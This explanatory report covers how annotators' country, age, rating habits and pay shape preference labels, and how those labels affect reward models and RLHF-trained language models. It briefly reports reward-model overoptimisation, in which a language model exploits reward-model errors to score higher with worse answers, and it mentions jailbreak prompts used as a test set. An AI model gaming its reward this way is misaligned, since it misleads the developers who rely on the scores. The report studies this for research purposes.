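If recruiting raters from every quadrant is too expensive, a developer might ask a language model to predict their judgements. Saakyan and colleagues tested this with four small models. They trained two on part of the human data and prompted the other two, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, to imitate raters from each quadrant. The models did better than always answering "unsafe" on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three test datasets with all four quadrants. Larger models might do better, but these results give no reason to replace human raters with a model that has only been given a description of their culture.

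Language models were somewhat more useful for deciding which items to send to a diverse group of people. On an equal mix of culturally sensitive and unanimously safe items from D3, the better of two trained models had an F1 score of 0.72, a modest gain over the 0.67 from flagging everything. F1 combines the share of sensitive items found with the share of flagged items that are sensitive. In practice only about one item in ten is sensitive, which would mean more false alarms.

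### Preferences vary within every country

Preferences measured directly also vary widely within each country, as the offensiveness ratings do. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose between four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's ordinary answer.

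In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four quadrants. Knowing that an annotator was Indian or French would therefore be a poor guide to which answer they wanted.

A dataset can also make people look more alike than they are if the answers they choose between are too similar. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Suppose 80% of annotators in one country and 30% in another would choose a religious message of condolence over a secular one, and that they agree about everything else. The same preferences would produce a 7.5-point difference between the countries' average preference rates if 15% of comparisons offered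 that choice, and a 30-point difference if 60% did.

PRISM shows how location could affect the ranking of models. Among 21 models, Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher with participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower with participants in Asia. Kirk and colleagues warn that even random samples of 100 people produce noisy rankings. Participants also raised different topics, with Americans asking about abortion more often than people from any other region, so the models were not tested on the same questions. Even among Americans there was no clear consensus. If participants in the representative US sample saw the most popular model's answer beside three others, they would choose it only about 45% of the time.

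### Age, politics and ethnicity

Other divisions between people can matter at least as much as country. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study by the recruitment platform Prolific in which 23,404 people in the UK and US compared 28 models. Participants held the same conversation with two anonymous models at once, then chose the better one or declared a tie.

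The researchers used an extended Bradley–Terry model, with adjustments for each participant's age, ethnicity and politics. They then measured how far each language model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

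These results don't show that age matters more than country, because country was not one of the three adjustments. Country may have mattered too. Magistral's rank differed by only one place between young Americans and young Britons, but among people aged 55 and over it was fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Ranks can exaggerate such gaps, because many models in the lower part of the table had almost the same score, so a slight change in preference could move one several places.

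A developer may mistake a difference between demographic groups for a difference between countries. If one vendor supplies mostly students in Kenya and another mostly retired professionals in Canada, their labels could differ because of age rather than nationality. Replacing the Kenyan students with Canadian students might then change the labels very little.

### Disagreement among Arabic speakers

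People from different countries may judge answers differently even when they share a language. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) asked native Arabic speakers from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria to rate how culturally appropriate six models' answers were for an Arabic-speaking audience. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 and explained each rating, giving 29,214 ratings across 1,623 prompts.

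Pairs of ratings were within one point of each other 74.1% of the time, but each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5. Nearly all of the raters gave coherent reasons, so these answers help show why people disagreed. They don't show how common such splits are, because they are the most extreme of 9,738 answers.

The model refused a prompt to write a Facebook post about the harms of the hijab. Two raters gave the refusal a 5 because it fitted Islamic values, while the third gave it a 1 because the model hadn't done the task. On political and religious questions, some raters wanted an even-handed account and others wanted an explicit Arab-Islamic position. The raters may have held different values or understood "culturally appropriate" differently.

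Some disagreements came from differences in raters' knowledge. When a prompt asked whether a man could marry two women at once, two raters gave the answer a 1 because it implied a limit of two wives, whereas the Qur'an permits up to four. The third gave it a 5. More training might have led these raters to agree, but it would be less likely to resolve the disagreement over another prompt, "Does God create evil?", where raters gave opposite scores and defended them with theological arguments.

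Individual raters also differed in strictness. The most lenient gave average scores of 4.0 to 4.3 and the strictest 1.0 to 2.1. Altinisik and colleagues do not break the disagreements down by region, so some may reflect differences between countries. The prompts were meant to bring out contrasts between Arab and Western views, not differences among Arabs. Even so, a developer who recorded the locale only as "Arabic" could get very different labels depending on which three raters were available.

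## Whether labels from different places can be compared

When annotators in two countries label the same answers differently, it is tempting to conclude that they have different values. The full argument has more steps:

1. Annotators in countries X and Y labelled the same items differently.
2. They understood the items, the instructions and the rating scale in the same way.
3. They were alike in other relevant respects, such as education, experience and pay.
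4. So people in X and Y hold different values.

Anyone can check the first step by counting labels, but the second and third are usually assumed. If either assumption is false, the labels might differ even though the values don't, or differences in values might not show up in the labels.

### Translation and language skills

Translating a rating scale can change what its labels mean. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites a study that measured the strength of rating words. In English, "good" scored 74 and "very good" scored 87, while their Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101. If these scores are taken at face value, a Japanese speaker has to like an answer more to call it "good" than an English speaker does to call it "very good".

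Translation can also change the items themselves. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes earlier work on translated aptitude tests, in which some questions behaved differently because translation had changed their linguistic difficulty, their format or how familiar their content was.

Keeping everything in English avoids translation, but the labels then depend on how well annotators know English. Harzing and colleagues randomly gave students in each country a questionnaire either in English or in their own language. On rating scales, answers differed less between countries when the questionnaire was in English. People may give more neutral answers in a foreign language because they lack confidence in it, or they may adapt their answers to the culture they associate with it. PRISM, D3 and CREHate all used English, so they may understate some differences between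 countries.

Even fluent readers can miss a cultural reference. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (Graziotin et al., 2020) gives the example of a programming test that uses imperial units, which would confuse many European developers for reasons unrelated to programming. Similarly, an annotator who doesn't get a joke may prefer the answer without it.

*Jury Duty* (2026) had five American and five mainland Chinese annotators judge the same images. The researchers recruited only people fluent in both cultures. This made misunderstandings less likely but, they acknowledge, probably also shrank the gap between the groups.

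### Habits in using a rating scale

People also have habits in how they use a scale, whatever they are rating, which survey researchers call response styles. Some people tend to agree with statements (acquiescence) and others to disagree, while some favour the ends of the scale and others the middle.

Anne-Wil Harzing's *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) summarises a 26-country study of how people use survey scales. Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the middle most often. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favoured the middle and avoided the ends, while those in India and Malaysia did roughly the reverse. Northern and Western Europeans were less likely to agree than Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans.

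In the later study of students in 16 countries, 28.2% of answers on a five-point scale were at the ends and 21.2% were in the middle. On a seven-point scale, the figures were 23.2% and 13.2%. Some fall is inevitable with more points to choose from, but countries also differed less, which is more useful to know. The F statistic, which compares variation between countries with variation within them, fell by 43% for extreme answers and 69% for middle ones, but by only 28% for agreement. The scale may not explain all of this, because undergraduates used the five-point version and MBA students used the seven-point version a few years later.

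Response styles can create an apparent pattern across countries. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed a study of love in 45 countries, which had found that people in more developed countries reported more intense love, up to a point, and less beyond it. When the reanalysis allowed for differences between countries in how readily people chose the ends of the scale, the standardised coefficient for this curve shrank from −0.29 to −0.14 and was no longer credibly different from zero.

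Comparisons between people and language models have the same problem. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models' answers to survey questions with those of Europeans. As a check, it includes an artificial model that always chooses the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, this model is 0.5 away from someone who always marks the ends but only 0.25 away from someone who always marks 0.25 or 0.75. It therefore seems to agree more with people who avoid the ends of the scale, although its answers don't depend on the questions.

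A common remedy is to subtract each person's average rating and divide by the spread of their ratings. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) does this to see whether group differences remain. But Harzing and colleagues warn that it can also remove true differences. If people in one country really consider more answers harmful, subtracting their averages will hide that difference.

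### What pairwise choice removes and what it leaves

Choosing between two answers avoids most of these habits. Harzing and colleagues also asked students to rank their three favourite solutions to a workplace problem, so nobody could agree with everything or stay in the middle. Likewise, someone who would score two answers 90 and 20 and someone who would score them 60 and 45 both choose the first.

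Rating habits can reappear when the form offers more options. Annotators who favour the ends of a scale may choose "much better" where others choose "slightly better", and some may call a tie more readily than others.

Suppose annotators in countries X and Y have the same preferences, with answer A scoring 0.85 more than answer B. Without a tie option, 70% in each country would choose A. Each annotator's impression of the gap varies around 0.85, following the logistic distribution behind the Bradley–Terry formula. Annotators in X declare a tie only if their impression is within 0.2 of zero, while those in Y declare one if it is within 1.

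| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 66% | 46% |
| Declare a tie | 8% | 40% |
| Choose B | 26% | 14% |
| Reward gap if the developer drops ties | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| Reward gap if each tie counts as half a vote for each answer | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Dropping the ties makes Y look keener on A than X is, and splitting them makes Y look less keen. Neither is true.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026), one annotator in India and one in Nigeria judged each of 100 comparisons, deciding which of two stories was closer to a third. They could give the lowest confidence score if both were equally close, but nobody did, so ties were not a problem. The Indian and Nigerian annotators agreed on 86% of the comparisons. However, we can't tell whether two Indian annotators would have agreed more often, and judging similarity may leave less room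 for taste than judging quality.

Even in a forced choice, labels depend on how annotators interpret the criterion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that "helpful" could mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so a retest would not reveal the difference.

### Differences in recruitment, education and pay

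Annotators from different countries who understand a task identically may still differ in more than nationality. For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked five crowdworkers from each of 12 countries whether AI models were showing behaviours such as political bias. The workers were paid their platform's standard local rates, from $5 an hour in India to $15 in Germany and Canada. They had to be "nationally or ethnically affiliated" with a country, which doesn't necessarily mean living there.

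Pay could affect who accepts the work and how much care they take, but these data can't show how. Agreement within a country averaged a weighted kappa of 0.37 in the six countries where workers earned $7 an hour or less, compared with 0.22 in the six where they earned at least $10. But India, where pay was lowest, had a kappa of only 0.13. Workers in each country also judged different material.

Paying annotators in different countries the same dollar rate doesn't make the groups equivalent, because a rate that is ordinary in a rich country may attract unusually qualified people in a poorer one. Thennal D K and Hatzel paid $19.50 an hour in both India and Nigeria, well above the median wage in each.

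Recruitment methods can vary within one project. *CultureConverse* (2026), a study of AI assistance in East and Southeast Asia, recruited regional experts, students from the team's own universities and, for languages it could not otherwise cover, specialists found through professional networks. A difference between two regions could therefore reflect a difference between students and specialists. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) required annotators to have lived in the country they represented for at least five of the previous 15 years, but most now lived in English-speaking countries.

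Even a narrow category such as "MBA student" can cover very different people. In Harzing and colleagues' study, the Indian students were on average 25 and had about two years' work experience, while the Dutch students were on average 39 and had 16 years' experience. Age was not related to response style in this study, but experience could easily affect opinions about management.

Education can also change how people use a scale. He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, found a general response style that favoured extreme answers over middle ones, even on factual questions. It was stronger among people with less education and lower literacy, and when there was background noise or another person was present. A vendor that recruits graduates in one country and school leavers in another could therefore produce a difference in labels that looks cultural.

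Developers can adjust for education or age if the groups overlap on those traits. If every annotator in country X is a student and every annotator in country Y is retired, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of country from that of age.

### Testing whether an item works the same way

Measurement invariance is the condition that a given label or score means the same thing in every group or period. For a harm label, it can be written as:

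P(label | perceived harm, group) = P(label | perceived harm)

Labels from different places can be compared if two people who consider an answer equally harmful have the same chance of labelling it "harmful", wherever they live. *A Meeting Report*, on a 2018 OECD conference, notes that formal tests of international surveys very often reject the assumption that people in different countries understand and answer questions in the same way. With thousands of respondents, though, such tests can also reject it because of differences too small to matter.

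Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance on a particular item, where people at the same overall level respond differently depending on their group. In an exam, the overall level is ability. For harm labels, it could be strictness, measured by how many of the other answers an annotator calls harmful.

Logistic regression is one of three main ways to look for DIF, according to Graziotin and colleagues. For each answer, the developer fits:

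log-odds of "harmful" = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G)

- S is the annotator's overall strictness. In the example below it is 0 for lenient annotators and 1 for strict ones, although real studies would use a finer score.
- G is the group, 0 for country X and 1 for country Y.
- If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the answer shows no DIF.
- If b₂ is not zero but b₃ is, annotators in Y are more (or less) likely to call the answer harmful by the same amount of log-odds at every level of strictness. This is uniform DIF.
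- If b₃ is not zero, the difference depends on strictness. This is non-uniform DIF.

In this example, 100 annotators in each of two countries, X and Y, judge three answers. X has 80 lenient annotators and 20 strict ones, and Y has 20 lenient and 80 strict. In X, 20% of the lenient annotators and 60% of the strict ones call each answer harmful, so the overall rate is 28%.

| | Lenient annotators in Y | Strict annotators in Y | Overall rate in Y | b₂ | b₃ |
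|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 20% | 60% | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 40% | 80% | 72% | 0.98 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | 50% | 60% | 58% | 1.39 | −1.39 |

For answer 1, the 24-point gap between the countries comes entirely from Y having more annotators who are strict. Answer 2 bothers annotators in Y more than equally strict annotators in X. Answer 3 divides only the lenient annotators.

If the developer leaves out the interaction for answer 2, the standard error of b₂ is about 0.38, so an estimate of 0.98 is unlikely to be due to chance. With five annotators in each country and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 1.7 and the test would be almost useless. A developer who tests hundreds of answers should also expect some false alarms.

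The same method could work for preference labels. S could be how often an annotator chose the more cautious answer in other comparisons, and the outcome would be whether they chose it in the comparison being examined.

Finding differential item functioning (DIF) doesn't show what caused it. The cause could be a mistranslated word or a real difference in values about one subject, such as religion. The group variable may also be a proxy for some other difference between the groups. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) acknowledges that an apparent gender effect on its test could come from the subjects that men and women study. Asking annotators to explain their labels would help distinguish these possibilities.

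The regression can also miss a problem that affects every item equally. If the translated word for "harmful" were milder than the original, annotators in Y would use it more often across all items. Their strictness scores would rise too, so no single answer would stand out.

### Calibrating people with shared examples

To detect a shift in the whole scale, the developer needs something that stays fixed. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. In one example, respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. They also rated Alison, who lacks clean drinking water, as do her neighbours. She and her neighbours support an opposition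 candidate who promises to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Alison's situation is the same for everyone, so if respondents in two countries rate it differently, they are probably using the scale differently.

A developer could have every annotator rate the same three reference answers, one poor, one middling and one good, among the other model answers. The simplest correction replaces each rating with its position relative to that annotator's ratings of the references. Three references give seven positions: 1 is below the poor reference, 2 is equal to it, 3 is between the poor and middling ones, and so on up to 7, which is above the good one.

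| | Poor reference | Middling reference | Good reference | New answer | Corrected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator in X | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Annotator in Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The annotator in Y gave the new answer a lower score than the annotator in X did, but only the annotator in Y thought it was as good as the best reference.

The method assumes that people apply the scale to the references as they do to everything else (response consistency), and that they all see the same level of quality in any given reference (vignette equivalence). Response consistency should be easier to satisfy with model answers than in health surveys, where people rate their own health and then a stranger's. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes* describes a closer parallel, in which refugees rated both the health care they had received and fictional visits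 to a doctor, such as one with a wait of several hours.

Vignette equivalence is the harder assumption to meet. If the middling reference is a blunt refusal and people in Y find bluntness rude, their low ratings of it will be treated as harsh use of the scale, and the correction will wrongly raise their other ratings. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions among older adults in eight African and Asian countries and found that neither held across countries.

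How people rank the references provides a partial check. As *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* explains, respondents may give two vignettes the same rating or rank them in an unexpected order. A single annotator who rates the poor answer above the good one may be careless, but if most annotators in a country do so, the developer should choose different references, ideally ones that differ in something uncontroversial, such as basic factual accuracy.

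### Why shared items matter

A crossed design keeps differences in the material from becoming differences between groups. In a nested design, a country's average label mixes two things:

average for a country = overall average + severity of its raters + content of its items

Suppose raters in X give an average harm score of 0.7 and raters in Y give 0.4, each on their own items. X's raters could be 0.3 harsher on equally harmful material, equally harsh on material that is 0.3 worse, or 0.2 more lenient on material that is 0.5 worse. All three explanations fit the averages exactly, and more labels of the same kind would not help to choose between them. If both groups rate the same items, the material is no longer a possible explanation, so a gap of 0.3 would mean that X's raters are 0.3 harsher.

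Ayad and colleagues used a nested design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 31 short scenarios for each of the 12 countries, 372 in total, adapting the same 11 underlying questions to local circumstances. The majority labels from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about implicit stereotyping than those from the other countries. This may be a cultural difference, or the stereotypes in those three countries' scenarios may have been more blatant.

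The scenarios used local material for a good reason. In one, an AI helped a user record a visit connected with *usog*, a Filipino folk belief about illness, and annotators had to judge whether the AI was endorsing the belief. German annotators might not have understood the scenario well enough to give a meaningful answer. Crossed designs, in which annotators from every place label the same items, make labels comparable, but they can exclude the subjects on which local knowledge matters most.

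A developer could give every country some shared items as well as its own. The developer could then use the shared items to estimate how severe each country's raters are, and subtract that estimate from the labels on local items. This works only if raters are equally severe on both kinds of item.

Many-facet Rasch models do something similar for individual raters by estimating each rater's severity separately from the item and the text. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used one to compare language models with people. It fixed the comments' hate-speech scores and the survey questions' difficulty at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated the remaining parameters from the language models' labels. Without fixed values or shared material, a harsh rater would look the same as a rater who happened to receive hateful comments.

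### Should a different reading be corrected?

Different readings of a task can make labels from different countries harder to compare, but they may also reflect how users in each country read the model's answers. If an idiom confuses a country's annotators or a refusal sounds rude to them, it will probably have the same effect on users there, and correcting the labels for such differences would throw away useful information.

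Some researchers want to preserve annotators' different interpretations. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences in what annotators believe the right label is, which may be equally defensible, from errors they make when they express those beliefs inconsistently. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of short texts and explain which parts of their background had influenced them. They recommend treating these explanations as a resource, although giving them took time and could be emotionally demanding.

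This reply is convincing when the difference comes from something users will also encounter, such as the model's idioms or refusals. Users never see the annotators' five-point scale, tie button or translated instructions, so a developer can correct for the effect of translating "good" into Japanese without overruling anyone's preferences in Japan. The reply also assumes that annotators resemble users, which is doubtful if the annotators live abroad or were chosen because they know two cultures well.

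The word "helpful" is a harder case because it appears in the instructions but also describes what users want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends improving the questions when annotators interpret a criterion differently, and considering personalised models when their values differ. To tell which applies, a developer could ask separately which answer is more informative, which is more supportive and which the annotator would rather receive. If annotators in X and Y agree on the first two questions but not the third, they understand the answers the same way but want different things from them.

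## What happens to reward models and trained models

Reward-model training treats all labels alike, so if fewer annotators choose an answer, its reward falls by the same amount whether annotators changed their minds, misread a translated instruction, or were replaced by people with different tastes. The effect on the finished model depends mainly on how evenly annotators were split at first.

### When a change in the mix reverses the reward

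In the earlier example of the Kitagawa method, group X preferred the concise answer 70% of the time in the first batch and group Y 45%. If those rates stay fixed and X supplies a share s of the labels, the pool's preference rate is 0.45 + 0.25s.

| Group X's share of labels | Pool prefers concise | Reward gap | Trained model gives concise answer (β = 0.05) | Trained model gives concise answer (β = 0.35) |
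|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 0.62 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 40% | 55% | 0.20 | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 12% | 43% |
| 0% | 45% | −0.20 | 2% | 36% |

The last two columns show the theoretical optimum described earlier for a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, using the weaker and stronger penalties (β) from Stiennon and colleagues.

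When X's share falls from 80% to 40%, the reward gap shrinks by two-thirds, but with the weaker penalty the trained model still gives the concise answer almost every time. When X's share falls another 40 points, to zero, the model gives the long answer almost every time, because the reward gap changes sign once X supplies less than 20% of the labels. A developer who watched only the model's behaviour could therefore miss a large change in the pool and then be surprised by the next one. A stronger penalty makes the transition more gradual, but the model then learns less from the labels.

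Such a reversal can happen only if the groups fall on opposite sides of 50%. If X preferred the concise answer 70% of the time and Y 55%, no mix of the two would flip the reward. Saakyan and colleagues' count of culturally sensitive items suggests that majorities in different groups rarely oppose each other, at least in safety ratings.

### Hidden context

In these calculations, the reward model's input does not include the group each label came from. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. An annotator's identity is one example. The date is another if preferences vary with the day or month, so criteria drift also creates hidden context.

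Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 unit less useful to each of these users, who make up 80% of the total, and 20 units more useful to each of the other 20%. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user. But if everyone votes for the answer that suits them, only 20% choose the one that mentions the grant, and its reward is 1.39 lower than the alternative's.

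The labels show which answer each student preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons of this kind are not enough to rank answers by their average usefulness. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences can let a small group with extreme views determine the result. Hidden context does less harm when it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. Under fairly mild conditions, the reward model then ranks answers by their average usefulness.

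With more than two answers, a reward model may even disagree with the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

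| | Share of votes against each other answer | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes puts B about 0.31 above A, which implies that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C in the dataset, A would come first. Including C raises the share of the pool that the first group must exceed for A to win from half to two-thirds. How far the mix of annotators must shift to reverse the ranking of two answers therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer includes.

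Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

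| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unmarked | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was a compromise between two standards, and no annotator had been asked to apply that compromise. Something similar could happen if a vendor changed its guidelines halfway through a project, or if annotators in two countries understood "better" differently.

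The team also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one, and used them to calculate how much of the variation in scores the text itself explained. In one version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the combined set. A low figure can be a sign of context that nobody recorded, but it doesn't identify the cause. The figures also can't be compared directly across versions of the method, since the harmlessness labels alone scored 0.53 in another version.

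A reward model can learn separate preferences for Thai or German prompts because the language indicates the annotators' locale. But when Americans and Nigerians both label English answers, the language doesn't show which group a label came from.

### Keeping or discarding earlier labels

Developers who collect labels in rounds must decide how many of the old ones to keep using. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared three options over four rounds: training the reward model on only the latest labels, on all labels so far, or on a sample that draws from every round but is no larger than one round's labels. The paper measured how well each option prevented overoptimisation, in which a language model exploits the reward model's mistakes and gets higher scores for worse answers.

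Training on all the labels, on a sample of them, or on only the latest round's labels worked better than a single round of training. Using all the labels worked best, and sampling was only slightly better than using the latest round. By the fourth round, the full set was four times as large as the other two, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its advantage to this extra data.

However, a large, fixed "gold" reward model chose between the answers in place of human annotators, so a label from the first round was as accurate as one from the fourth. The experiment supports keeping old labels when preferences are stable, but it doesn't test what happens when preferences drift.

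Suppose annotators prefer the concise answer 65%, 60%, 50% and 45% of the time in four equal rounds. The combined rate is 55%, which gives a reward gap of 0.20 in favour of the concise answer. The latest round alone gives a gap of −0.20. If the developer wants to match current preferences, the combined rate is 10 percentage points too high, however many labels there are. The latest round's rate doesn't have this bias, but it is noisier because it uses fewer labels. Combining the rounds gives the smaller expected squared error with 18 or fewer such labels per round, and using only the latest round is better with 19 or more.

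That calculation assumes that the latest labels are the right target. If the rate fell because a vendor replaced a representative workforce with an unrepresentative one, the old labels would be the better target. Llama 3's reward model and DPO used different rounds of labels, so drift could have given them conflicting targets.

Wolf and colleagues also compared restarting from the original language model in each round with continuing from the previous round's model. Restarting was more reliable, because models that had overoptimised in an early round often failed to recover. A model trained on a bad batch of labels might also be hard to repair with better labels later, although the experiment didn't test this.

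### Training separate models on different groups' labels

The most direct way to test whether annotators' backgrounds affect a model is to train a separate copy on each group's labels. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. All participants rated answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. In the study's regression, men rated toxicity 18% lower than women did, and Black participants rated emotional awareness 44% higher than White participants did.

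The team then used DPO to train seven language models on an equal number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Average difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

These differences of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points are all statistically significant, but they don't show that some groups give better feedback. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by one standard of emotional awareness, and a model trained on Black participants' ratings might have done better if Black participants had judged it. Ali and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whose standard the experts shared.

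The effects also appeared only in the quality that people had rated. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models in the liberal–conservative and White–Black comparisons did not differ significantly in toxicity.

How the developer processed the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, while training on the majority rating for each answer lowered it by 0.158. This difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Training only on answers on which all raters agreed lowered toxicity by 0.039.

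The amount of data may explain some of this. The 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 different answers, and raters disagreed about roughly 85% of those, so requiring full agreement would have left about 260 answers. But averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer, and it lowered toxicity by 0.229. Majority voting therefore seems to have discarded useful information as well as reduced the number of labels. A developer who changed the aggregation rule between two batches could easily mistake the effect for a change in the annotators.

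A smaller experiment trained a separate model for each country, which Ali and colleagues did not do with their American and German ratings. It used DPO on about 600 preference pairs each from PRISM participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. The pairs came from everyday conversations, and the experiment tested whether training on them would also move a model's answers to unrelated survey questions towards that country's opinions. It found no reliable sign of this. The American and British models matched their own country slightly better than the others, the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse, and all four confidence intervals included zero.

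The two models differed faintly in style, such as more colons from the American model and more question marks from the British one. But only 3 of 22 features differed reliably, when about one would be expected to by chance, and a classifier could tell the models' texts apart only 53% of the time. Two models trained on the same country's labels might have differed just as much, but the experiment didn't test this. The null result doesn't rule out an effect in a commercial system, because the experiment used so few labels and a language model of only half a billion parameters.

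### Can reward models tell cultures apart?

A reward model can favour culturally appropriate answers only if it can recognise which answers suit which culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called CARB to test this. It contains 8,576 prompts about common knowledge, values, safety and language use across ten cultures, each represented by a language. For each prompt, the reward model has to pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

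The best model in 2025, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%. It and six others in the top ten were general language models acting as judges. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a score, averaged 73.0%. Safety was the easiest subject and values the hardest, with the largest differences between cultures. Models generally did better in languages with more training data, but English was not always the strongest. Qwen3-235B scored 71.5% in English, 79.8% in Thai and 83.4% in German.

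In a further test, the team altered answers from three cultures. Changing the cultural content, such as a custom, should change the score a lot, while rewording or translating the answer should change it little. The best reward models behaved this way, but weaker ones reacted more to wording, language and explicit cultural labels than to the content. If a weaker model were trained on feedback from annotators in several countries, it might reward answers for looking local rather than for fitting local preferences.

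The CARB team also used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model, and the copies trained with reward models that had higher CARB scores did better on three cultural tests. CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in results, compared with less than 10% for a benchmark translated from English. Some of this link may reflect general ability, since a stronger reward model is likely to be better at many things. GPT-4o also helped write CARB's questions and graded two of the three cultural tests, so the measures were not fully independent.

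The benchmark doesn't compare annotator pools, so a low score can't be traced to a shortage of annotators from a particular country. It also doesn't directly measure local preferences. Most of the wrong answers were produced by giving a language model information about the wrong culture, so the task is closer to spotting a cultural error than to choosing between two answers that both fit the culture.

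### Did African annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies" became abruptly more common, even in podcasts, according to research summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). A popular explanation blames the annotators' locale. Hern (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, set it out in a *Guardian* column:

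1. ChatGPT uses "delve" far more often than people generally do.
2. The word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.
3. AI companies outsource feedback work to English-speaking countries where labour is cheap.
4. The workers' own English therefore found its way into the model.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth does not necessarily follow. Hern's example of an outsourced worker is a content moderator in Kenya, not a Nigerian choosing between answers. The argument also needs evidence that Nigerians worked on the model in question and that their feedback favoured "delve" more than other people's would have.

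Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue thousands of medical abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. One version had only been trained to predict text, while the other had also been through instruction training and DPO. The second version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the first.

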